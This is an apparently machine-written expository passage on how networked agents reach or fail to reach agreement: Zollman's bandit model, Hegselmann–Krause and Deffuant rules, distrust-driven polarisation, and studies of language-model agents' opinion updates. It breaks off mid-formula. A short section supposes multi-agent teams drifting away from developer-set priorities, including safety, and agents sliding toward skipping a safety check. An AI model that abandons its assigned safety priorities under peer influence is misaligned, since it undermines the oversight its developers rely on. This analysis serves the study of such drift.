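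A short calculation gives the figure for the complete network. Everyone sees the same results, so all log-odds move together, and the group gives up on the better option only when its most confident member does. If that agent starts with credence c in the better option, the chance that the evidence ever lowers that credence to 0.5 is at most (1 − c)/c, and close to that if each round moves beliefs only slightly. This limit averages about 1/(N − 1) when c is the highest of N random credences. It is 11 per cent for ten agents, 19 per cent for six (after a small correction for groups in which nobody starts above 0.5) and 1 per cent for a hundred.

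An agent that never communicates settles on the better option only 31 per cent of the time. In a group of ten such agents, at least one does so 97 per cent of the time, but on average only three do. The ring succeeds about as often as at least one of the isolated agents does, and when it succeeds, the whole group settles on the better option.

The ring is more reliable than the complete network but much slower. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from the simulation with 100 agents. The complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Adding agents speeds up a complete network, because everyone gets more evidence each round, but slows a ring, because information has further to travel.

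Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six agents. Density, the share of possible links that are present, predicted success better than any other common measure, and denser networks succeeded less often. Clustering, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are linked to one another, was also harmful and added a little to the prediction. In four of the five most reliable networks of six, removing any one link would have split the group.

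In Zollman's simulations, it made no difference how unequally the links were distributed. When agents average their beliefs, the hub of a star harms the group through its influence, but in these simulations the harm came from how many agents saw the same unlucky results at once. After a disappointing round, about four times as many agents switched options in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still testing, it was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network.

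### Why averaging agents don't have this problem

Averaging agents lose no accuracy by converging quickly in a complete network. This is consistent with Zollman's result, because averaging agents have all their evidence at the start, whereas Zollman's scientists "are not passive observers", and their beliefs determine which evidence they gather next.

If the ten purchasing agents had to order from the new supplier in every round, whatever they believed, more links would only help, because a complete network that had been misled would soon recover. After three rounds it would have pooled 30 trials, and the chance that most of them had gone badly would be 0.6 per cent, down from 4.7 per cent after one round.

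Agents that share documents to answer a question are close to the averaging case, because the documents already exist. Agents that choose which explanation of a software fault to investigate are closer to Zollman's case, because they may never collect evidence for an explanation they have dropped. A team often does both kinds of work, so pooling everything may help it in one phase and hurt it in another.

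### How often the effect appears

Rosenstock and colleagues call the ring's advantage over the complete network the Zollman effect, and their main objection is that it occurs only in a small range of conditions. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage is under two percentage points if the better option succeeds 51 per cent of the time, and zero at 52.5 per cent or more. It shrinks because unlucky batches become rarer. The share of batches with fewer than 500 successes falls from 46 per cent at Zollman's setting to about 25 per cent at a success rate of 51 per cent and 5 per cent at 52.5. The effect also shrinks as the group grows or as agents make more trials per round. Zollman had reported that the order of the three networks stays the same for any settings. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations the order never reversed, but over most of the range the networks were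 equally reliable and the ring was just slower.

The objection is sound, but it applies less to small teams with expensive trials. How much a group can learn from a round of results depends on the number of trials as well as the gap between the options. Suppose a new supplier delivers on time 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. The gap is a hundred times Zollman's, but an agent that places one order per round with the new supplier will still get a late delivery, and so misleading evidence, 40 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect is stronger when agents run fewer trials per round.

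Their second point, which is harder to answer, is that the effect appears precisely where good data are scarce, so sharing less would leave even less data for agents that already have too little. They prefer agents that keep testing both options or that demand more data before dropping one. In the example of the ten purchasing agents, requiring each to place three orders before any gives up reduces the group's risk from 4.7 to 0.6 per cent, even though the agents still share all their results.

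The amount of exploration can reverse the ranking of networks. Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes try the other at random. A ring of eight agents earned more than a complete network when agents explored 5 per cent of the time, but less when they explored 35 per cent of the time. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

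Critics, including Frey and Šešelja in papers from 2017, have also questioned the model's assumptions and asked how far such models apply to real scientific communities. The results change, for instance, if agents care about conforming as well as about payoffs. In Weatherall and O'Connor's *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), each agent adds to an option's expected payoff a bonus k for every neighbour that chose it and subtracts k for every neighbour that didn't. Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 0.55 from the new option and 0.50 from the old, and both its neighbours use the old. It will choose the old option if k is above 0.0125. If it has nine neighbours, all using the old option, a k above 0.0028 is enough. In general, the wish to conform made groups less accurate, and in some networks it left them permanently divided.

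Other changes favour dense networks. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner found that better-connected groups did better when some members were only trying to win the others over to their own view. In Michalski and colleagues' simulations, links came and went as they do in real social networks. Because there was too little contact, some agents never heard the evidence, and disconnected parts of the group could settle on different answers. Sometimes the group could agree only after the links changed.

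### Stubborn agents instead of missing links

A group can preserve diversity without cutting any links if some of its members are hard to persuade. A complete network abandons an option only when its most confident member does. By the calculation above, if one of the ten agents starts with a credence of 0.99, the chance of abandoning the better option falls from 11 per cent to at most about 1 per cent. But if the option is worse, the credence of an agent testing it alone at Zollman's settings would take about 570 rounds on average to fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

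Zollman studied this remedy in 2010 with agents that could assign any success rate to each option. He found that extreme starting beliefs protected a group much as sparse links did. But when agents had both extreme beliefs and few links, their diversity became so stable that they failed to agree on the better option. Diversity helps a group only if it eventually ends, so agents that can't be persuaded are as much of an obstacle as agents that give up at once.

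*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes the same argument about a wider set of mechanisms, including individual inertia, errors in passing on solutions and sparse networks. Each widens the range of solutions the group considers or slows the spread of any one of them. A developer can therefore choose whichever is easiest to implement. For a team of language models, an instruction for one agent to keep pursuing the less popular option for a fixed number of steps may be easier to enforce than restrictions on who reads whose messages.

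### What happens when people search together

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Much of the dispute goes back to a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman. Their agents searched for solutions to problems with many local peaks, which are solutions better than any similar one but not the best overall. Agents in less connected networks explored more widely and could do better on complex problems, because a good but suboptimal solution didn't reach everyone at once.

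Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this with people in 2012. Groups of sixteen searched a grid for high payoffs over fifteen rounds, and each participant saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Because everyone had three neighbours, the density was the same in all eight networks. Only the average path length varied, from 2.20 to 3.87 links between two participants, averaged over all pairs. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex problems, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman had predicted.

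He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, re-analysed 232 games from that experiment. The average payoff was 4.65 points lower for each additional link of average path length, a difference of nearly 8 points between the networks with the shortest and longest paths. The evidence is moderate, with a p-value of 0.010 if each game counts as an observation but 0.082 if each of the eight networks does.

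Mason and Watts attributed the disagreement to participants copying their neighbours only partially and imprecisely, which kept the group diverse even when information spread quickly. In the re-analysis, 54 per cent of participants' choices lay within three grid cells of a spot that a neighbour had chosen in the previous round. The task also favours short paths more than Zollman's does, because each spot on the grid has a fixed payoff. A trial therefore can't mislead anyone about that spot, and a good discovery remains good for everyone who copies it.

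Other experiments found some benefit from less contact. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. They also cite a 2015 study by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson that found some evidence for an effect like Zollman's. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer found in 2018 that groups whose members interacted intermittently could outperform groups in constant contact, because the breaks restored independent exploration. Intermittent contact is meant to combine a sparse network's protection against settling too early with a dense network's speed.

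Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic showed in 2016 that a network's effect also depends on how its members learn from one another. After two decades of such work, Zollman (2025) concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

### Language models in the same search task

He and colleagues repeated the Mason–Watts experiment with groups of sixteen agents based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used the same eight networks and 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty, with payoffs from 0 to 100. For comparison, they ran agents that used Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing where to search next.

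With the ordinary prompt, the network made no significant difference. The agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. When sixteen agents try the same spot, they learn nothing new from their neighbours' first results. He and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agents to choose their first spot at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network never made a difference of more than 3 points.

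Once the agents started at random, shorter paths helped them, as they had helped people. Each additional link of average path length lowered the score by 1.37 points (p = 0.003). The effect appeared only in the running total, because by the last round the agents had converged and the networks' scores were level. He and colleagues found no sign of the advantage that Lazer and Friedman had predicted for longer paths on harder landscapes.

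The agents also copied more than people did and gained less from it. The table compares them with the participants in the original experiment and with one of the Bayesian optimisers. Copying means choosing a spot within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. The last column shows how strongly copying correlated with payoff across individuals.

| Searchers | Choices that copied a neighbour | Correlation between copying and payoff |
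|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Language model, ordinary prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 |
| Bayesian optimiser (expected improvement) | 75% | 0.87–0.90 |

The language models seem to have followed their neighbours' positions with little regard for the payoffs there. By the last round, agents were on average only two or three cells apart, compared with about ten for people. Even with a random start, the models came within a point of the maximum payoff in only 62 to 76 per cent of games, depending on the difficulty, while the Bayesian optimisers did so in 91 to 99 per cent.

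If agents are this similar, giving them different starting points may matter more than changing who sees whom. But the study used one model and one basic prompt, and other models may not all start at the centre.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) comes closer to Zollman's setting. In one of its six games, ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose in each of 20 rounds between a safe reward of 10 and an unknown option that cost 8 to try and always paid 24. Every agent received an anonymous summary that included the best reward found so far, and the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could also see.

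The group's total payoff, with later rounds discounted, rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 with all 90 possible links. It would have been 1,283 if everyone had always chosen the safe option and 2,053 if everyone had always chosen the unknown one. When the number of links was held at 40, the payoff varied by less than 2 per cent across four layouts.

More visibility did harm in other games. In one, agents could keep their tokens or contribute to a shared pool that benefited everyone, and the total payoff fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents imitating one another's low contributions. The harm came from a conflict between private and common interests, whereas Zollman's agents all share a goal and err through bad luck.

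That kind of bad luck can't happen in the explore-or-exploit game, because the unknown option gives the same reward every time and a single trial reveals its value. To recreate Zollman's problem, the option would have to give a high reward only some of the time, so that a few poor early results could lead the whole group to abandon it.

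## Agents that listen only to similar agents, and the split into clusters

Dense groups can agree too early, but other groups never agree, even though every member can hear every other, because agents disregard opinions that are too far from their own. An agent's confidence bound is the largest difference of opinion at which it still listens. According to Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), two models of this behaviour appeared independently in 2000, one by Ulrich Krause and Rainer Hegselmann and the other by Guillaume Deffuant and co-authors.

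### Two rules

Both models describe an opinion as a number, usually between 0 and 1, and write the confidence bound as ε. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, all agents move at once, and each adopts the plain average of the opinions within its bound, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/|Iᵢ|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over the agents j in Iᵢ

Iᵢ is the set of agents j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε, and |Iᵢ| is the number of agents in it. This is DeGroot's averaging, except that an agent's weights depend on current opinions and so can change from round to round.

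Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves part of the way towards the other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]
xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ[xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

The number μ, at most ½, sets how far they move. At μ = ½ they meet in the middle.

### How many clusters form

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, asked when such a group ends in consensus, in two camps (polarisation) or in more than two (fragmentation). Suppose that many agents start evenly spread between 0 and 1. An agent more than ε from either end hears as many opinions above its own as below, so it doesn't move at first, but an agent near 0 hears mostly higher opinions and moves up. After one round, everyone who started between 0 and ε is between ε/2 and ε. This crowded band then pulls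 in agents from further inside, leaving fewer agents in the stretch they came from. If a gap wider than ε opens there, the agents on either side never hear each other again.

Under this rule, large, densely connected groups need a bound of about 0.2 to reach consensus, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). If the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the group grows, the bound needed is 0.5. Complete consensus under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule also requires a bound of 0.5.

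Deffuant and co-authors give a rule of thumb for the number of clusters below the 0.5 threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of ε produces about 1/(2ε) clusters, rounded down, so a bound of 0.2 produces two clusters and a bound of 0.1 produces five. The rule also predicts a single cluster from about 0.25 upwards, rather than from 0.5, because it counts only large clusters. Zheng and Porter (2026) use the rule in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* and ignore clusters with less than a tenth of the agents. Between 0.25 and 0.5, one large cluster can coexist with a few leftover agents.

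Widening the confidence bound doesn't always bring a group closer to agreement. Hegselmann (2023) concedes in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* that the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", as Lorenz had described in 2006. The 2002 analysis had suggested that they were smooth.

### What one agent in the middle can do

Suppose six purchasing agents put the probability that the glove supplier is open at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a bound of 0.3. The lower three and the upper three ignore each other's estimates, because even the closest of these, 0.2 and 0.7, are 0.5 apart. After one round the agents settle into two clusters, at 0.1 and 0.8.

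Now add a seventh agent at 0.45.

| Round | Lower three agents | Middle agent | Upper three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.71, 0.80, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.69, 0.77, 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.67, 0.74, 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.25 (all three) | 0.45 | 0.65 (all three) |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
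| 7 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At first only one agent in each camp can hear the new middle agent. These two move slightly inwards, and their camps follow. By the fourth round everyone hears the middle agent, and by the seventh the camps are close enough to hear each other. The middle agent never moves and never persuades the far members of either camp directly.

The newcomer hasn't brought any better evidence either. Before it arrived, three of the six agents leaned towards the supplier being open and three towards it being closed. Now all seven lean towards closed, which is right if the supplier has closed and wrong if it is open. The rule compares opinions only with one another, never with the world, so neither the split nor the agreement shows which opinion is right.

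The effect also depends on the newcomer's starting opinion. At 0.55 it hears only the upper camp and joins it, leaving clusters at 0.1 and about 0.74. At 0.48 it still brings everyone together if the bound is 0.3, but not if the bound is 0.33. With the wider bound it hears two members of the upper camp and only one of the lower, moves to 0.545 in the first round, and can no longer hear anyone in the lower camp. This is a small example of the irregularity Hegselmann describes, in which more open-minded agents end up divided.

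The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with μ = ½ never unites these seven agents. As soon as the middle agent meets someone from the lower camp, it moves to 0.325 or below, too far from the upper camp to interact with it. Meeting someone from the upper camp cuts it off from the lower camp in the same way. With a smaller μ, it moves less at each meeting and can keep interacting with both camps. This fits simulations by Starnini and colleagues, in which slow adjustment lets intermediate opinions last long enough for agents far from the centre to use them as stepping stones.

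### Sparse networks and sources that never change

*Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (Molignini, 2025) reports simulations of the Hegselmann–Krause rule on random networks of 50 to 500 agents, with 1,000 networks for each setting. Density ranged from 0, for a network with just enough links to connect all the agents, to 1, for one that links every pair of agents. Molignini counted a run as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of the agents shared an opinion.

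In dense networks of 50 agents, the change from many clusters to full agreement happened within a narrow range of bounds around 0.25, and in larger groups this range moved towards 0.2. In sparse networks, the range was almost five times as wide, and some agents stayed outside the main cluster even when the bound was large, because none of their few neighbours held an opinion close enough to theirs.

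Unexpectedly, at bounds around 0.2 and densities below 0.15, adding links first helped the group agree and then divided it again. Molignini suggests that the extra links strengthen local clusters of opinion, but this is an interpretation. Dense links also did harm in Zollman's simulations, but his agents were collecting evidence, and these agents are not. The smallest of these groups has 50 agents, whereas in a team of ten a single agent's position can decide the outcome.

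Zheng and Porter added two sources with fixed opinions to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model to represent partisan media. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the sources sit at −M and M. One time in ten, an agent consults a source instead of a peer, usually the source nearer its own view. The source influences the agent even if their opinions differ by more than the agent's confidence bound. For language-model agents, a document that everyone reads and nobody edits would have the same role.

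With the sources present, the simulations ended in one cluster or two, never more. When there was one, it didn't always stay in the middle. Zheng and Porter approximate the speed at which a cluster at x moves by

¼p[M tanh(5x/2) − x]

where p is the chance of consulting a source. The first term is the net pull of the two sources, and the second draws the cluster back to the centre. For small x, tanh(5x/2) is about 5x/2, so a slight chance displacement grows if 5M/2 is greater than 1, which means M above 0.4. With M = 0.5, the equation has the cluster come to rest at about 0.36, most of the way to one of the sources. Since the sources mirror each other exactly, chance determines which one it approaches.

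The 5 in the equation measures how strongly agents prefer the nearer source. If it were 2 or less, agents would not drift, wherever the sources were on this scale. If the agents on a hospital team mostly consult whichever document they already agree with, the team might hold a balanced position between a cost-cutting policy and a safety manual for a while, then drift towards one of them.

### Three causes of lasting division

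Bounded confidence divides a group because agents ignore opinions too far from their own. Agents can also stay divided while listening to everyone if each remains anchored to its initial opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. When agents exchange evidence about a question with a correct answer, they can split because they distrust evidence from those who disagree with them.

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) took the model of scientists that Zollman used and added distrust between those who disagree. Their example is chronic Lyme disease. Physicians disagree about whether the infection survives a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's results.

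In the model, an agent that receives a report E doesn't fully believe that E happened. Its new credence in a hypothesis H is

P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not E) × [1 − P′(E)]

where P′(E), its trust in the report, is

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, m·d) × [1 − P(E)]

Here d is the difference between the two agents' credences, m is the strength of distrust, and P(E) is the probability the agent gave to E before the report. An agent with the same credence as the sender believes the report completely. Once m·d reaches 1, the report does not change the agent's credences.

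Suppose that a new supplier delivers on time 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent, and that the agents know only that the new one's rate is either 60 or 40. One agent has a credence of 0.6 that the rate is 60 and places ten orders per round with the new supplier. Another, the sceptic, has a credence of 0.3, stays with the old supplier and reads the first agent's reports. With m = 2, the sceptic ignores any agent whose credence differs from its own by more than 0.5. If six of the ten orders arrive on time in each round, the first agent's credence rises from 0.60 to 0.77, 0.88 and 0.94, and the sceptic's rises from 0.30 to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.43. Both move towards the truth in every round, but the first agent moves faster, so after three rounds they are 0.51 apart and the sceptic stops listening for good. Had it believed the reports fully, it would have reached 0.83.

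O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents in complete networks, so everyone saw all the evidence. Across all their settings, 50 per cent of runs ended divided, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth and 10 per cent in agreement on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these shares too seriously, because they depend on which settings were tried, and a run with a single lasting dissenter counted as divided. Without distrust, every run ends in agreement. More distrust left more agents with the wrong belief, and the number was usually somewhat higher when agents took evidence from a peer whose beliefs were far from their own as a reason to believe the opposite.

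Some distrust is useful, because a biased source can easily mislead a group that trusts everyone. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results differ statistically from most others', instead of sources whose beliefs differ from one's own. For Lyme disease, they propose a review by independent researchers whom both sides might trust. These reviewers would play much the same role as the seventh purchasing agent, except that they would bring evidence.

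Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In Weatherall and O'Connor's *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents decide how much to trust a peer based on its beliefs about two unrelated questions. If half the group is certain of one answer to the first question and the other half is certain of the other answer, disagreement on the second question tends to follow the same split. A fixed identity, such as a political party, could play the same role as the first belief. Disagreements also line up in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, but there they eventually disappear, whereas in this model they last.

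How to end a division depends on its cause. Hiding the sender's opinion from a report should help agents that distrust senders with different beliefs, but not agents anchored to their own starting views. An intermediate agent can reunite a group with bounded confidence, but it should not help anchored agents, because they already hear everyone.

### Six language models discuss policy

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, tested which of these patterns language models follow. In each group, ten agents based on the same model discussed government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Every agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and the personas' starting views were evenly spaced from opposition to support. In each round, every agent read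 the previous round's statements, wrote its own, and then rated six survey items from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the ratings to a score from −1 to 1 and ran five groups per model.

Disagreement was measured by dispersion, the standard deviation of the ten scores, which began at 0.47. In a control, each agent answered the same survey 20 times without discussion, seeing only its own past answers. In another condition, called selective attention, each agent named the peers it took seriously, based only on their statements, and then heard only from those peers.

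| Model | Final dispersion, no discussion | Final dispersion, everyone heard | Final dispersion, selective attention | Preference for similar peers | Best-fitting opinion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 | +0.49 | anchoring (5 of 5 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | +0.33 | pull towards the extremes (5 of 5) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 | +0.17 | drift to a common value (4 of 5) |
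| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.00 | anchoring (5 of 5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.04 | anchoring (5 of 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.01 | undecided |

An agent's preference for similar peers is the average distance to the peers it dropped minus the average distance to those it kept. The best-fitting models are for the groups in which all agents heard each other.

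In every group that talked, the agents' answers ended closer together than they began, but talking was not always the cause. Opus 5 agents converged just as much when they only answered the survey repeatedly. Without discussion, GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart, and talking prevented this.

Only GPT-4.1 and, more weakly, Sonnet 5 clearly chose to listen to agents with similar views. In GPT-4.1's groups, this preference kept two camps apart. In Sonnet 5's groups, views ended slightly closer together when agents chose whom to listen to than when everyone heard everyone, so a preference for similar peers doesn't by itself preserve disagreement.

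Bounded confidence was one of the candidates but wasn't the best fit for any of the six. The label "anchoring" covers quite different outcomes, from lasting disagreement in GPT-4.1 to near-consensus in GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence for anchoring was strong in GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation that started from the agents' first opinions predicted their later ones with an error of 0.12, compared with 0.38 for assuming that no agent changed its opinion. For GPT-4.1 the errors were 0.20 and 0.26, a much smaller improvement.

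For five of the models, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran groups with five strong supporters and five strong opponents of subsidies. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. The table shows how discussion changed the results.

| Model | Final dispersion, no discussion | Final dispersion, discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
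| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Here the control shows that peers changed the agents' positions, most of all in Opus 5. Forty per cent of its agents left their assigned side, but only 20 per cent crossed to the other, so the others who left presumably ended exactly in the middle.

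Group labels divided agents the most. When agents carried a label matching their starting view and gave more weight to their own group, dispersion rose from 0.47 to 0.58 among GPT-4.1 agents but fell or held steady in the other models. Agents that all started neutral did not split in any group, even under selective attention, so the conditions in this study could preserve or widen a division but never created one.

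The results come from two issues, both in economic policy, with three to five runs per condition. On the second issue, a four-day working week, the models ranked in much the same order as on the first, but the best-fitting opinion model changed for Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-4.1's final dispersion was 0.34 on the first issue and 0.21 on the second. Each group used a single model, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model that holds its position talks to one that gives way. Neither issue has a correct answer to measure the groups against.

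### When to expect clusters of values

Agents that share a model, instructions and a neutral starting point are unlikely to split into camps with different values just by talking. A split is more likely if a developer gives them opposed priorities, for example by telling five hospital agents to cut costs and five to put safety first. The risk grows if agents choose whose notes to read, carry team labels, or run on a model that holds its assigned position. If the model yields to other agents instead, a split is less likely, but the agents may abandon the priorities their developer gave them, including safety.

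If agents also judge how reliable others are by those agents' priorities, disagreement over values could lead to disagreement over facts. The cost-cutters might stop believing the safety team's delivery reports, much as agents stop trusting one another's evidence in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

A confidence bound can protect a group when only one agent's values change. Suppose that nine agents start at 0 on a scale of willingness to skip the safety check and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a bound of 0.3. If the tenth jumps to 0.6 and stays there, the others ignore it, and it remains a cluster of one. But if it moves only to 0.25 and stays there, the others gradually move up to join it. It can then move to 0.5, and they will follow again.

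## Whether language-model agents update as the theorems assume

The averaging theorems hold for any agent that follows the averaging rule. How well they describe a team of language models depends on how the models revise their opinions. Several studies from 2026 measured these revisions and mostly found that the models do not follow the rule, but the studies disagree about how much of the theory still applies.

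### What the theorems require of an agent

Dhayalkar separates three assumptions behind the averaging theorems. One is that an agent's new opinion stays within the range of the opinions it has just seen, including its own. This secures agreement by keeping the group's opinions from spreading apart. If agents can overshoot that range by up to δ, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions can widen by up to 2δ in a single round, because the highest opinion may rise by δ while the lowest falls by δ.

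The theorems also assume that exchanges don't shift the group's average belief. If two purchasing agents put the probability that the glove supplier is open at 0.8 and 0.4, and each moves halfway towards the other, both arrive at 0.6 and their average is unchanged. In networks with unequal influence, the plain average can change, but the average weighted by influence can't. The value the agents agree on therefore depends on the evidence they started with.

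The theorems also assume that the weight one agent gives another doesn't depend on the content or wording of the message. A developer can then use the table of weights to calculate how quickly the agents will agree and what they will agree on, without reading any messages.

### Agreement at the predicted speed, in the wrong place

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had groups of 20 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss a topic for 80 rounds. The eight topics, which included bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism and remote work, have no agreed right answer. Each agent's starting position (for, neutral or against) was random. The researchers prompted some agents to give their own previous opinion 80 per cent of the weight and others to give it 60 per cent, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. The intended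 weights were therefore known. Another model rated every statement, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

The agents mostly reached agreement. In 315 runs, the standard deviation of their opinions ended at 0.083 on average, compared with about 0.4 for random starting positions. The theory predicts that disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue. That is 3.1 rounds if λ₂ is 0.8, 6.6 if it is 0.9 and 13.5 if it is 0.95. The halving times in 110 runs were close to this prediction.

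The agents did not converge on the opinion the averaging rule predicts, which is the influence-weighted average of their starting opinions. The typical gap was 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the rule predicted the right category 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60 per cent of the time.

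Twenty random starting positions largely cancel out, so the averaging rule predicts an outcome near the neutral midpoint in most runs. An error of 0.32 therefore means that the groups usually took a side, which depended on the topic. In 150 further runs on bitcoin and veganism, the groups started with a large majority for or against. Groups that began against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began in favour often turned against it. On veganism, groups drifted in favour instead.

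A bias that all agents share can explain why the speed was right and the place wrong. Suppose that every agent averages as instructed and then shifts by the same small amount b:

x(t+1) = T x(t) + b

The shift moves every agent equally, so the differences between agents still shrink at the usual rate. But the influence-weighted average moves by b in every round. Measuring only how fast the agents agree would therefore not reveal the bias.

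Part of the agreement came from the prompts. In 108 runs without numerical weights, the final standard deviation was 0.165, twice as large.

### Measuring the update itself

Dhayalkar measured single updates in eight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The model sees a claim and a short conversation in which it appears to have already put its confidence at, say, 80 per cent. It then reads that another participant's estimate is 40 per cent and gives a new figure. The experiment combined seven starting positions, seven positions for the other participant, 45 claims and four wordings. With control questions that mentioned no other participant, this gave 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in total.

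The realised weight describes how far the agent moved towards its peer:

λ = (x′ − x)/(xⱼ − x)

Here x is the agent's old credence, x′ its new one and xⱼ the peer's. An agent that moves from 0.8 to 0.6 after hearing 0.4 has a realised weight of 0.5. If it moves to 0.3 instead, the weight is 1.25. If it moves up to 0.9, the weight is −0.25. Averaging allows only weights from 0 to 1.

In the table, the third column counts only moves outside the range that the model's own drift, measured in the control questions, doesn't explain. The fourth covers exchanges in which the two positions were at least 0.30 apart. The next two give the average change per exchange in the pair's mean credence, and the last gives the result of simulations with 10,000 agents.

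| Model | Moves outside the range | The same, allowing for own drift | Moves away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims | Simulated populations end up believing false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 | no |
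| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 | mostly |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 | mostly |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 | no |

All three assumptions fail, but the first fails less badly than the second column suggests. Much of the movement outside the range also happens when nobody else has spoken, because the models change their answers whenever someone asks them to reconsider. This weakens Dhayalkar's interpretation of negative weights as active repulsion. For example, an agent at 0.5 might have dropped to 0.4 without hearing from its peer, but drops only to 0.45 after hearing 0.9. Its realised weight on the peer is −0.125, even though the peer pulled it upwards. Still, no table of non-negative weights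 can produce such a move.

A rule that adds a pull towards the agent's own hidden belief can. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, fitted one of this form to agents that each hear one neighbour:

x′ = x + α(xⱼ − x) + β(h − x)

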